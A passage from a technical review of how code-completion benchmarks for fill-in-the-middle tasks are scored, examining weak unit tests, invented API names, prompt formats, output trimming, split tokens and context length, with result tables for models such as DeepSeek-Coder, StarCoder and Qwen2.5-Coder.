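| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (base) | 43.5% | 40.9% | 37.6% | 30.6% |
| CodeQwen 7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 27.2% |
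| StarCoder2 7B | 20.9% | 16.5% | 19.1% | 17.3% |

These models are old, but their scores show how much weak tests can matter. DeepSeek-Coder's drop in TypeScript means that about 12 of its roughly 65 passes under the original tests, nearly one in five, were false. The six models kept the same order in both languages, but DeepSeek-Coder's lead over CodeQwen in TypeScript shrank from 7.5 points to 3.4.

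The improved tests still missed about 15% of the Python mutants and 32% of the TypeScript ones. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them. Others are probably real mistakes that a model could make without losing a point.

Tests can also reject code that works. One function in *RepoMasterEval* looks up an object in a database, and the missing code has to store the object if it isn't there and then return it. The test replaces the database with a stand-in that never finds anything, and requires exactly one lookup. A completion that stores the object and then fetches it from the database could work in the real program but would fail this test.

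### Code with invented names

Some errors show up as soon as the program runs. For example, a model may write `df.remove_nulls()`, which looks like a command from pandas, a Python library for data tables, but doesn't exist. Such a mistake barely lowers a text similarity score when the rest of the line is correct.

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *DELULU* around invented names: nonexistent methods, parameters that a function doesn't accept, undefined variables, and imports of nonexistent modules. The team took code from public GitHub projects and had Claude Sonnet write a false version of each completion that differed in only one name. Four other language models then judged the true and false versions. The team kept a pair if at least one judge accepted the false version, or if at least two rejected the true one.

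They verified the remaining pairs by running both versions. The true version had to run without an error, and the false one had to produce the right type of error, such as an import error for a nonexistent module. Three experienced programmers then reviewed the 1,957 pairs that passed. They accepted 1,744 unchanged, edited 207, which the team ran again, and rejected six. The final 1,951 tasks are in seven languages and cover only 950 distinct gaps, because some tasks pair the same gap with different invented names.

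Erfanian and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. The best, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, had a pass@1 of 84.5%. Its lowest score was 77.1%, on imports, and it scored between 85.1% and 90.6% on the other types. The surrounding code often shows whether a variable exists, but information about which packages exist has to come from the model's training.

In *DELULU*, pass@1 measures only whether the completed file compiles or runs without an error. There are no unit tests, so a completion with real names and faulty logic can pass. A completion can also fail without containing an invented name. StarCoder2 with 15 billion parameters had a pass@1 of only 37.2%, and the team notes that StarCoder2 models often keep writing after filling the gap. The team trimmed this model's output before scoring, but that can't always repair such a completion.

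The benchmark also reports how often a completion is closer to the false version than to the true one, which happened in only 0.7% to 2.0% of cases, depending on the model. This probably underestimates how often models invent names, because a model can invent a different name from the one Claude chose. The best model was closer to the false version in 1.0% of completions and failed in 15.5%, so its real rate of invented names is probably between those two figures.

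The team also tested whether language models could replace running the code. Eight models judged the true and false versions of every completion, and a model got credit for a pair only if it was right about both. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 92.1%, and GPT-4o-mini scored lowest, at 52.3%. Newer models may do better, but even the best judge in the study accepted about 6% of the false versions. Where code can run, running it is the safer way to find this type of error.

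### Gaps with several reasonable answers

Many gaps have more than one good answer. *C3-Bench* (2026) took gaps from HumanEval and SAFIM, used language models to rewrite the missing code in very different ways, and kept only the versions that passed all the unit tests. More than half of the cases ended up with three distinct working versions.

In one example, a program has to find two routes through a labyrinth that meet only at the start and the end, and the missing function searches for a route. The function could use depth-first search with a list of places still to visit, recursive depth-first search, or breadth-first search. All three versions pass the tests, but a benchmark with a single reference completion would give full marks to only one of them.

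A programmer may still have a preference, so *C3-Bench* adds an instruction to each gap. In 1,286 of its 2,195 tasks, the instruction describes how the code should work. Unit tests check whether the code is correct, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges whether it follows the instruction. The judge agreed with experienced Python programmers 98% of the time. In the other 909 tasks, the instruction limits how much to write, for example to a single `for` block. A program checks the length or structure of the completion without running unit tests.

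On tasks that specify how the code should work, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B passed the tests in 58.1% of cases and followed the instruction in 38.7%. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 72.1% and 62.9%. If these are shares of the same tasks, as they seem to be, Qwen solved about one task in five correctly but not in the requested way. When the developers removed the instructions, pass@1 barely changed, but far fewer completions used the requested method.

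Other instructions describe what the code should do and can change pass@1 a lot. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* introduces IFIM, a training method that gives the instruction its own place in the prompt next to the prefix and suffix. To test it, the team used 312 single-line gaps from HumanEval-Infilling, with the functions' descriptions removed, and 256 gaps from *RepoMasterEval*. GPT-4.1 wrote a one-sentence instruction for each gap, and two of the researchers checked the instructions and revised the poor ones. The table shows pass@1 for base models before IFIM training, with the instruction as a comment at the end of the prefix.

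| Model | Source of gaps | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | HumanEval-Infilling | 68.6% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | HumanEval-Infilling | 76.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | RepoMasterEval | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | RepoMasterEval | 10.2% | 18.4% |

On the HumanEval gaps, adding a one-sentence instruction eliminated about half of DeepSeek-Coder's failures and more than 60% of Qwen's. Both models could often write the right code once the prompt stated what the programmer wanted. The results probably overstate the effect of stating this intention, because GPT-4.1 wrote the instructions with access to the missing code. "Check if the length of the word is 1", for example, is almost the answer in English. After IFIM training, the models reached 93.6% and 95.8% on these gaps with the same instructions.

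The team then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the HumanEval instructions to contradict the original code. In one function, the missing line adds the current character to a new text, and the new instruction is to add an underscore instead. The ordinary DeepSeek-Coder still wrote the original line. The IFIM version added an underscore, as instructed, and failed the test.

Across all the gaps, the IFIM version followed 80.9% of the contradictory instructions and passed 56.7% of the original tests. The ordinary model followed only 54.4% of the instructions but passed slightly more tests, 59.6%. The IFIM version scored lower on the tests even though it followed more of the instructions, because the tests were written for what the original programmer wanted.

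### Does text similarity agree with tests and people?

Text similarity is a poor way to tell whether an individual piece of code works. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) used tests to determine which generated functions behaved like a given original, then checked whether edit similarity could detect them. At a threshold that accepted only 1% of the functions that behaved differently, edit similarity identified between 14% and 27% of those that behaved like the original, depending on the programming language. The study used whole functions, which probably leave more room for variation than a short gap.

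*David vs. Goliath* (2025), a paper on generating driving scenarios, describes an earlier study that compared automatic metrics with three types of human rating. Edit similarity matched the ratings better than BLEU, a word-overlap metric from machine translation, but not as well as pass@k. A combination of edit similarity and pass@k matched them best. One possible reason is that people also care how much of the code they would have to change, so a nearly correct line can be useful even if it fails every test.

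Similarity scores averaged over many gaps can also agree well with pass rates. In the *DELULU* results, edit similarity and pass@1 put the 11 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. However, the Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters had the same edit similarity, 0.625, but pass rates of 43.6% and 71.1%.

*C3-Bench* shows a much larger disagreement. On its tasks about how code should work, o1 passed more tests and followed more instructions than Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, but its edit similarity was only 31.3 out of 100, compared with 46.7 for Qwen. The prompts may explain part of this, since Qwen received marker tokens and o1 received a written request. The length of the missing code probably matters too. It averages about 16 tokens in *DELULU*, where getting the name right is often enough, and 73 tokens in these *C3-Bench* tasks, where there are many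 ways to write working code. Edit similarity is therefore easier to trust for short, tightly constrained gaps than for whole blocks or functions.

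## How much of a score comes from the prompt format and the trimming of the output?

The people running a benchmark have to decide how to present the gap to the model and how much of its output to keep before scoring it. Either decision can change the same model's score by tens of percentage points and can change which of two models scores higher.

### Five ways to present the same gap

For SAFIM, the benchmark built mostly from contest programs, Gong and colleagues compared five prompt formats:

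| Format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right | The prefix only |
| PSM | The prefix, then the suffix, with marker tokens |
| SPM | The suffix, then the prefix, so that the model continues straight from the prefix |
| Instructed prefix feeding (IPF) | The program with a placeholder in the gap, an instruction to complete the masked part, and the prefix again |
| One-shot | A small solved example, then the real gap in PSM style |

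The prefix-suffix-middle (PSM) format needs a model that has learned marker tokens. Suffix-prefix-middle (SPM) and instructed prefix feeding (IPF) prompts both end with the prefix, so a model without fill-in-the-middle (FIM) training can continue from there. The one-shot format is meant for chat models.

The next table shows pass@1 on SAFIM's algorithmic blocks, with all outputs trimmed the same way. None of these models is current, so the scores are useful only as evidence about measurement.

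| Model | PSM | SPM | One-shot | IPF | Left-to-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 16B | – | 25.9% | 0.4% | 15.2% | 24.6% |
| InCoder 6B | 25.2% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 12.2% | 18.1% |
| Code Llama 13B | 10.2% | 41.4% | 16.1% | 30.9% | 32.3% |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 44.0% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 57.4% | 59.9% | 33.8% | 41.6% |

Code Llama 13B scored four times as high with SPM as with PSM. With PSM it did far worse than with no suffix, although the suffix contains useful information. On HumanEval-Infilling, however, the Code Llama paper found that PSM worked better than SPM. The model can evidently use PSM prompts, so something about the prompts or gaps in this test probably didn't match its training. Testing only PSM would have made Code Llama 13B look much weaker than InCoder 6B.

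Bavarian and colleagues had already measured this kind of mismatch in a controlled experiment. A model trained only on SPM filled 58.6% of single-line gaps when tested with SPM, but only 2.3% when tested with PSM. A model trained only on PSM filled 58.3% with PSM and 62.5% with SPM. PSM training data occasionally includes strings in their SPM layout, but SPM training data never includes anything like an ordinary PSM prompt.

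The choice of format also affected a published comparison. When Fried and colleagues introduced InCoder, they gave FIM-trained models PSM prompts and other models IPF prompts. Under this rule, InCoder 6B scores 25.2% on SAFIM and CodeGen 16B scores 15.2%. But CodeGen reaches 25.9% with SPM, which the earlier comparison left out. That eliminates InCoder's ten-point lead, though CodeGen isn't clearly better, since a 0.7-point difference could be chance.

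The best format can also depend on the type of gap, even for a single model. Code Llama 34B, which had no FIM training, scored higher with SPM than with IPF on algorithmic blocks (38.5% against 35.4%), but higher with IPF on API calls (56.5% against 47.7%).

### Why models write past the end of the gap

A completion can fail even when every line in it is correct, if it repeats code that the suffix already contains. Suppose the missing line in the vowel counter is `if letter in "aeiou":`, and a model writes it and then adds the next line, `total += 1`. The finished function then contains that line twice, so it adds 2 for every vowel and returns 2 for "cat". If the model also writes `return total`, Python raises an indentation error, because the indented line that follows no longer belongs to a block.

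Some models have no way to stop; CodeGen, for example, can't produce an end marker. When filling a gap in a contest program that counts "10" and "01", it wrote some code for the program's loop, copied the lines after the gap, and then kept producing empty lines.

A model with FIM training can fail to produce its end marker at the right point. Bavarian and colleagues explain that many gaps have good completions of different lengths, so the end marker shares probability with every plausible continuation. If the model samples each token according to its probability, it may skip the marker even where stopping is likely. It may then write its own ending and ignore the suffix, or copy the suffix and repeat it indefinitely. Bavarian and colleagues recommend generating several completions and preferring those that finish with an end marker, which a code editor could also do.

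### How SAFIM trims the output

Truncation, or trimming, cuts off the surplus before scoring. SAFIM's method uses the syntax tree. Suppose the missing block is `total += 1` and a model writes:

```
            total += 1
    return total

print(count_vowels("cat"))
```

The algorithm removes lines one at a time from the end of the output until what remains forms one complete block and the rest of the program keeps its original nesting, as shown by indentation in Python or curly braces in the other languages. Removing the `print` call and the blank line isn't enough, because `return total` is outside the loop. Removing that line too leaves only `total += 1`. Both conditions then hold, and the program goes to the unit tests. If no part of the output fits, the completion counts as a compile error.

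For conditions and API calls, the algorithm instead starts with nothing and adds characters from the output until they form a valid expression and the rest of the program has the same syntax tree as the original. For chat models, an earlier step separates the code from any explanation.

Trimming doesn't remove all surplus code. If a model completing a function that counts vowels writes `total += 1` twice with the same indentation, the two lines are a valid block, so the trimming algorithm keeps both and the function counts every vowel twice.

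The effect on algorithmic blocks varied enormously between models:

| Model | Pass@1, untrimmed | Pass@1, trimmed | Programs that don't run, untrimmed | Programs that don't run, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 16B | 0.0% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 17.9% |
| Code Llama 34B | 1.0% | 38.5% | 94.5% | 14.7% |
| Code Llama 13B | 16.4% | 41.4% | 64.6% | 10.9% |
| InCoder 6B | 21.8% | 25.2% | 25.7% | 13.2% |
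| StarCoder 15.5B | 42.7% | 44.1% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 59.7% | 60.8% | 8.0% | 4.0% |

StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder usually stopped generating on their own, so trimming raised their scores by little more than a point. CodeGen's entire score depended on trimming. InCoder 6B led Code Llama 13B by 5 points before trimming but trailed it by 16 afterward.

### Is a trimmed score fairer?

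Gong and colleagues argue that trimming allows a fair comparison with models that can't stop by themselves. The trimmed score shows that CodeGen often writes the right code for the gap, but without trimming it would score no better than a model that writes nonsense.

A programmer would not get this result in an editor. SAFIM's algorithm uses information about what kind of code is missing and how the original program was nested, but an editor has only the prefix and suffix. It could cut the output until the file parses, but more than one cut may give valid code, and the file may have other errors. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* that code often does not parse while somebody is typing it.

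SAFIM's main results also favor models tested with more prompt formats, because they generally use the format with which each model scored highest on the benchmark itself. On algorithmic blocks, SAFIM tested StarCoder with five formats but GPT-4 only with one-shot prompts. GPT-3.5's scores on the same tasks ranged from 23.2% to 31.2% across four formats, so GPT-4 might have scored well above its 42.1% with another format.

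Picking the best of several results also inflates the score by chance. With 310 API calls, a score near 60% has a standard error of almost three points. If five formats were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of the five would be about three points too high on average. The actual inflation is probably smaller because all formats are tested on the same gaps. On the 8,781 algorithmic blocks, it should be well under one point.

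*SAFIM Benchmark*, the page for the benchmark's software, tells people to choose a prompt format that suits their model and the task before they submit results to the leaderboard. Two entries can therefore differ in their prompts as well as in their models. It would be better to choose the format on a separate set of gaps and then test only that format on the benchmark.

The best answer to the objection about trimming is to publish scores with and without it. The untrimmed score reflects the result of inserting the output unchanged in an editor, while the trimmed score comes closer to measuring whether the model can produce the right code. Erfanian and colleagues reported both when they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on about 100,000 completions that ended exactly where the gap ended. They measured exact match on the raw output and again after cutting it to the number of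 lines in the reference completion.

| Gaps | Original, untrimmed | Original, trimmed | Fine-tuned, untrimmed | Fine-tuned, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DELULU* | 42.9% | 48.8% | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| SAFIM blocks, new set | 13.4% | 37.6% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| SAFIM control-flow expressions | 4.8% | 7.6% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

On *DELULU*, the benchmark of invented names, 13 of the 19 points gained remain after trimming, so most of the improvement is in the code itself. On the SAFIM blocks, the fine-tuned model leads by almost 20 points without trimming but trails by almost 5 with it. The model had learned when to stop generating, but it reproduced the original code slightly less often.

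The control-flow scores show a weakness of trimming by lines. A missing condition is only part of a line, so keeping the whole first line of the output can leave extra code. The trimmed score then doesn't reliably measure how well the model can fill in the condition.

Results are also hard to compare if only some models' output is trimmed. In the original *DELULU* study, Erfanian and colleagues trimmed the output of the StarCoder2 and Code Llama models to as many lines as the reference completion, but not that of the Qwen2.5-Coder models.

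*Code2LoRA* (2026), a paper on adapting code models to changing software projects, shows how much trimming can affect a comparison of training methods. The models fill in short values in test code, and the trimming rule keeps only the output up to the first line break or even the first comma. Without trimming, a fully fine-tuned baseline falls from 51.4% exact match to 14.8%, while the paper's own method scores the same, so its lead would grow from less than 15 points to about 50.

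### Teaching a model how much is left to write

*Horizon-Length Prediction* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2024) criticizes benchmarks for trimming outputs using information about the expected answer. RepoEval and CrossCodeLongEval, two benchmarks with gaps from whole projects, cut the output to the number of lines in the reference completion. CrossCodeEval cuts it after the first complete statement, and SAFIM looks for the kind of structure that is missing. None of these rules would work for an arbitrary gap in an editor, and the paper argues that the rules make models look better at FIM than they are.

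The study scored four FIM-trained models on SAFIM with and without trimming. It also trained a second version of each model with horizon-length prediction (HLP), a method meant to help models stop in the right place. The table shows averages over SAFIM's categories.

| Model | Trimmed | Untrimmed | Untrimmed, with HLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 52.9% | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 63.2% | 61.4% | 61.9% |
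| StarCoder2 3B | 57.5% | 53.4% | 55.6% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 59.7% | 56.5% | 57.9% |

Without trimming, the scores fall by 2 to 5 points and the order of the models stays the same. The objection that trimming inflates scores is valid, but for models with FIM training the overestimate is modest compared with CodeGen's 26 points.

In ordinary FIM training, the end marker is the only token that directly teaches a model where to stop. HLP adds a second exercise at every token of the middle, in which the model estimates what share of the middle is still to come. If the middle has $M$ tokens and the model has reached token $t$, the correct answer is

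$$y_t = \frac{M - t}{M}.$$

Horizon-length prediction (HLP) trains a model to predict what fraction of the missing code it still has to write. After two tokens out of five, for example, the answer is 0.6. The model makes this prediction only during training, so it doesn't slow down completions. On SAFIM, HLP recovered between about a quarter and a half of the points that models lost when their output wasn't trimmed.

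The team also tested whether the models' internal states encode how much of the missing code is left to write. A linear regression on those states explained only 36% to 52% of the variation in the remaining share for ordinary models, but more than 91% for models trained with HLP.

Trimming can't repair a completion that puts statements in the wrong order. In one of the paper's examples, the missing code has to create a voice object and then end with `self.recognizer = speech.`, because the suffix starts with `Recognizer()`. The model generated both statements but failed to plan for the suffix. It wrote the whole recognizer statement first and the voice statement second, which left `Recognizer()` attached to the wrong line. Cutting the output after `speech.` would make the suffix fit but delete the voice statement.

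### When trimming removes correct code

A fixed trimming rule can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025), in *From Output to Evaluation*, give an example from a function that counts even and odd digits. The missing line is `for i in str(abs(num)):`, which loops over the digits and ignores any minus sign. Their model instead wrote five lines that work just as well: the first four convert the number to text without any minus sign, and the fifth loops over the characters. But the usual rule for single-line gaps keeps only the first line, `if num < 0:`, so the function fails.

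Three researchers at Nvidia fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models on about a million fill-in-the-middle examples and compared raw and trimmed outputs. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval-Infilling for the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model.

| Gaps | Original, raw | Original, trimmed | Fine-tuned, raw | Fine-tuned, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-line | 74.7% | 77.0% | 94.8% | 91.4% |
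| Multi-line | 47.7% | 56.9% | 76.5% | 68.7% |
| Random-span | 5.9% | 22.7% | 37.6% | 48.0% |

Trimming raised the original model's scores on all three kinds of gap. After fine-tuning, it lowered scores by 3 to 8 points on gaps made of whole lines but still raised them by 10 on random spans. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average over the three kinds only moved from 69.6% to 69.4%.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that raw output is good enough when a fine-tuned model fills in whole lines. That conclusion may depend on the kinds of gap in their training data. They used a language model to cut Python functions into random spans, algorithmic blocks, control-flow expressions, API calls and assignments. The first four also appear in the benchmarks, so the models were trained to stop in the right places for those gaps, but the gaps in an editor are more varied.

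For other cases, they recommend deleting any text at the end of the completion that repeats the start of the suffix, and any text at the start of the completion that repeats the end of the prefix. An editor could apply this rule, because the rule needs only the code around the gap. It would fix the vowel counter with the extra `total += 1` if the spacing matches. But it can also damage correct code. Suppose `len(word)` is missing from `print(len(word))`. The correct completion ends with a closing parenthesis and the suffix starts with one, so the rule deletes a parenthesis that the program needs.

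### Gaps that start or end inside a token

Random-span gaps are also difficult because a cut between two characters can split a token. If `letter` is normally one token and the prefix stops after `lett`, the prompt has to represent those four characters with other tokens. These were rarely followed by `er` in the training data, where the whole word was almost always a single token, so the model may assign a low probability to the obvious ending.

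Punctuation causes the same problem. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) gives an example in which a code prompt ends with a closing parenthesis and the model fails to add the colon that should follow. The model's vocabulary has a single token for `):`, so a parenthesis on its own suggests that no colon comes next. A programmer who pauses after typing `def count_vowels(word)` could easily create such a prompt.

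*Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) found that pass@1 on code can drop by about 14% to 22% when a prompt ends partway through a word and nothing corrects for it. The paper corrects for this by backing up and accepting only tokens that match the characters already typed. A simpler version, called token healing, removes one token from the end of the prompt and lets the model regenerate it. *Are you going to finish that?* found that shortcuts like this gave mixed results. A more thorough method, which considers every sequence of tokens that could cover the prompt, solved a simple copying task every time.

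Training can also prepare a model for split tokens. A model that Bavarian and colleagues trained on gaps cut at arbitrary characters passed 32.1% of random-span gaps, while one trained on gaps cut only between tokens passed 10.2%. The two were almost equal on whole lines. *Empowering Character-level Text Infilling by Eliminating Sub-Tokens* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by having the model write complete lines. The prompt gives the characters that the first line must start with and those that the last line must end with, so the model never has to continue from half a token.

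Split tokens can also change which prompt format works best. Bavarian and colleagues' PSM-trained model did better with SPM prompts on whole lines, but on random spans it scored 36.2% with PSM and 27.4% with SPM. Their SPM layout puts the completion directly after the prefix, and the PSM-only training data probably had no examples of a token broken at that point.

Benchmarks that cut code only at line breaks rarely split a token. SAFIM's gaps never start inside a word, but some may start inside a token. In many vocabularies, a word and the space before it form one token, so a prefix that ends with `if` and a space can split the first token of the condition.

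### Search-and-replace prompts for chat models

Marker tokens don't fit the conversation format of chat models, so benchmarks usually give these models a written request to fill the gap. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Completion to Editing*, compared such requests with search-and-replace prompts. A comment marks the gap, and the model first copies the code around it into a "search" block. It then writes a "replace" block with the gap filled. For the vowel counter, the answer could be:

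```
SEARCH
    for letter in word:
/* MIDDLE CODE TO COMPLETE */
            total += 1
REPLACE
    for letter in word:
        if letter in "aeiou":
            total += 1
```

A program then finds the first piece of code in the file and replaces it with the second. The model is supposed to repeat lines from after the gap, so repeating them causes no duplication.

The table shows average scores on SAFIM. For written requests, the team tried three versions and reported the best.

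| Model | Written request | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.0% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 53.4% | 63.4% |
| o3-mini | 35.8% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B Instruct | 38.5% | 54.4% |
| SRI-Coder 32B | 9.8% | 69.9% |

These models are no longer current, but they show how misleading a single format can be. GPT-4o scores almost 18 points higher than o3-mini with written requests, but 6 points lower with search-and-replace. SRI-Coder is the team's own model, fine-tuned from the Qwen2.5-Coder base model on 20,000 search-and-replace examples and 60,000 general programming instructions. It scores 60 points higher with search-and-replace than with written requests, which brings it level with the base model's 70.0% with marker tokens.

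Search-and-replace doesn't always win. On CrossCodeLongEval, OpenAI's o1 had 26.6% exact matches with a written request and 24.4% with search-and-replace.

The new format also changes the task by letting the model edit up to ten lines of code around the gap. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a version of CrossCodeEval with errors planted near the gaps. The Qwen2.5-Coder 32B base model, with ordinary FIM prompts, scored 0% exact match, while SRI-Coder scored 33.0%. A FIM model can only insert text, so it could not correct those errors.

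## How do the surrounding context and its length change a score?

Planted errors are an extreme case, but ordinary code around a gap also affects scores. Suppose the missing line in the vowel counter is `if is_vowel(letter):`, and the programmer has imported `is_vowel` from another file, `letters.py`. A capable model could still get this line wrong for any of three reasons:

- The file is longer than the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. The benchmark's software cuts off the top of the file, and the import goes with it.
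- The prompt contains the whole file but nothing from `letters.py`, so the model has to guess what `is_vowel` expects.
- Everything the model needs is in the prompt, along with thousands of tokens of other code, and the model fails to use it.

A longer window only keeps relevant code from being cut off, and adding more code can make the model less likely to use the relevant part. The score doesn't show which problem occurred. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) draws similar distinctions for agents, separating cases where the necessary code is unavailable, isn't retrieved, is badly placed in the prompt, or isn't used.

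### Do SAFIM's tasks fit into 2,048 tokens?

Gong and colleagues write that input size does not bias SAFIM's results, because every model they tested accepts at least 2,048 tokens and most tasks have fewer than 6,000 characters. They estimate 3 to 4 characters of code per token, so 6,000 characters make 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, which is just within the limit.

At three to four characters per token, 2,048 tokens hold between 6,144 and 8,192 characters. Of the 17,720 tasks, 424 have more than 8,000 characters, and almost none of these can fit. Whether tasks between 6,144 and 8,000 characters fit depends on how a model's vocabulary divides the code.

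C# is the most doubtful case because its programs are wordier. The code around a C# gap averages 6,675 bytes, or about 1,670 to 2,225 tokens, not counting the problem description. This average doesn't show how many C# tasks are too long, because a few long files can raise it considerably. If 900 of the 1,084 C# tasks averaged 4,000 bytes, the other 184 would need to average only about 19,800 bytes to produce the same figure.

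The prompt format also affects the prompt's length. Instructed prefix feeding includes the prefix twice, so a 4,500-character program with a gap near the end becomes a prompt of almost 9,000 characters. This could overflow a small context window on tasks that fit in the other formats.

For the benchmark as a whole, the claim is roughly right. If a model failed all 424 of the longest tasks because of their length, its overall pass rate would fall by at most 2.4 percentage points. But if all 424 were in C#, they would make up 39% of the C# tasks. The loss would also differ between models, since CodeGen's window is 2,048 tokens and StarCoder's is about 8,000. SAFIM could settle the matter by reporting the share of prompts that exceeded each model's window, counted with that model's own tokenizer.

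### What a cut removes

When a prompt is too long, the benchmark's software has to cut part of it, and the task changes depending on which part it cuts. In left-to-right completion, it usually cuts from the left, which keeps the code closest to the cursor. In fill-in-the-middle (FIM) completion, the effect of a left cut depends on the prompt format. A prompt in prefix-suffix-middle order loses the top of the file, which in SAFIM contains the problem description. A prompt in suffix-prefix-middle order loses the start of the suffix, the code immediately after the gap, which is often the best evidence of where the completion has to stop.

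Cutting a prefix-suffix-middle prompt from the right removes the marker that tells the model to start writing the middle. It is safer to shorten the two parts before assembling the prompt, cutting the prefix from the left and the suffix from the right, which keeps the code nearest the gap on both sides. The evaluator still has to decide how much of the context window each side gets. If the prefix fills the window, the task becomes left-to-right completion, even if the results are labeled fill-in-the-middle.

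Shortening the context can remove something essential even when the nearest code is kept. *RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) measured this for left-to-right completion. In this benchmark, a model predicts the next line of a Python or Java file without seeing the suffix. The target line is one of three kinds: the first line in the file that uses code from another file, a later line that does so, or a line that needs no other file.

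A preliminary experiment tested OpenAI's Codex on the same lines with six different prompts, using 5,000 lines of each kind per language. The table shows exact-match scores for Python. Codex is long out of date, but the comparison between prompts is still useful.

| Prompt | First use of another file | Later use | No other file needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 preceding lines | 7.3% | 36.3% | 36.3% |
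| 120 preceding lines | 8.0% | 43.4% | 38.6% |
| Imports and 30 lines | 22.3% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| Imports and 120 lines | 23.6% | 44.8% | 40.8% |
| Code from other files and 30 lines | 19.6% | 41.6% | 39.1% |
| Code from other files, imports and 30 lines | 28.4% | 43.3% | 41.2% |

When the missing code used another file for the first time, showing the model four times as many preceding lines raised the score by less than one point, while restoring the import statements raised it by 15. Imports are short, but they are usually at the top of the file, so truncating the context from the left removes them first. For later uses, showing 90 more lines raised the score by 7 points, probably because those lines often contained an earlier use that the model could copy.

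The lines in this experiment came from older GitHub code that may have been in Codex's training data, so the scores may be too high. Some of the gains could also come from memorization, if more context makes it easier for Codex to reproduce a file it was trained on.

### Adding code from other files

*CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests completions that depend on other files. It has about 10,000 gaps from 1,002 GitHub projects in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#, all created between March and June 2023.

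To find suitable gaps, the team replaced each import from the same project with an empty class and ran a tool that reports undefined names. In the example with `letters.py`, the empty class would make `is_vowel` undefined, showing that the line depends on the other file. The team kept only the first use of each name in a file, so that a model couldn't copy it from an earlier use. They also discarded gaps that a small model, StarCoderBase 1B, completed correctly from the current file alone.

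The prompts could include up to 512 tokens from other files. A search program compared the last ten lines before the gap with ten-line pieces of the rest of the project and added the five most similar pieces to the prompt. In a third condition, the search also used the reference completion. An editor could never do this, but the condition gives an estimate of how much a better search might help. The table shows exact-match scores for the 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoder.

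| Code in the prompt | Python | Java | TypeScript | C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current file only | 8.8% | 10.0% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| With retrieved code | 15.7% | 17.5% | 8.3% | 13.6% |
| With code retrieved using the answer | 21.0% | 19.9% | 11.0% | 20.1% |

Retrieved code nearly doubled the Python score and tripled the C# score. These gains don't apply to completion in general, because every gap was chosen to require another file. Removing the gaps that StarCoderBase 1B could already complete also lowered the starting scores of StarCoder, a related model. This removal is the main reason StarCoderBase 1B scored only 0.2% in Python when given just the current file.

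Even when the search for context used the reference answer, about four in five Python completions didn't match it. Some failed because the search returned the wrong ten lines. In others, the model was given the right code but didn't use it, or wrote something correct that differed from the reference.

The paper also counts the individual completions that changed, but these counts look wrong. With retrieved code, StarCoder reportedly gained 376 correct Python completions and lost 192 of the 235 it had before, which leaves only 43 gaps that it filled correctly both times. We would expect 37 if the two sets of successes were unrelated, and the real overlap should be far larger because some gaps are much easier than others. The other models show the same near-random overlap, as does the comparison between the two kinds of retrieval, where the prompts must often have been almost identical. The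 team may have compared results that were in different orders. That would not affect the overall scores, but the counts of gains and losses are not safe to use.

CrossCodeEval scores from different papers are hard to compare. Every task includes a suffix, but the original tests were left-to-right. *CARET* (2026) describes the standard method as retrieving code based on the prefix and then prompting with only the retrieved code and the prefix. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) limited the whole input to 2,048 tokens and the code from other files to 512. Zhang and colleagues, who developed search-and-replace prompts, allowed 8,000 tokens and included the suffix. In their tests, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B reached 57.1% exact match and DeepSeek-V3-Base 61.9%. Better models surely account for much of the improvement over StarCoder, but the suffix and the larger window may also have contributed.

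### When more code lowers the score

In another part of RepoBench, the software retrieves code from other files before the model predicts the next line. Liu and colleagues allowed 6,400 tokens per prompt, which fits the context windows of both Codex and StarCoder. One type of prompt used all of these tokens for the current file. The others included at most 60 lines of the current file and filled the remaining space with code from other files. The table shows exact match over all three kinds of line. For Java, the StarCoder column shows results for the related model StarCoderBase.

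| Code in the prompt | Codex, Python | StarCoder, Python | Codex, Java | StarCoder, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current file only | 33.2% | 37.7% | 40.4% | 27.9% |
| With random code from other files | 34.2% | 35.4% | 40.8% | 24.2% |
| With similar code from other files | 37.1% | 37.1% | 41.8% | 25.7% |

Code from other files raised Codex's score but lowered StarCoder's, so whether a benchmark includes it affects which model it favors. In Python, StarCoder led by 4.5 points without that code, but the two models tied when it was included.

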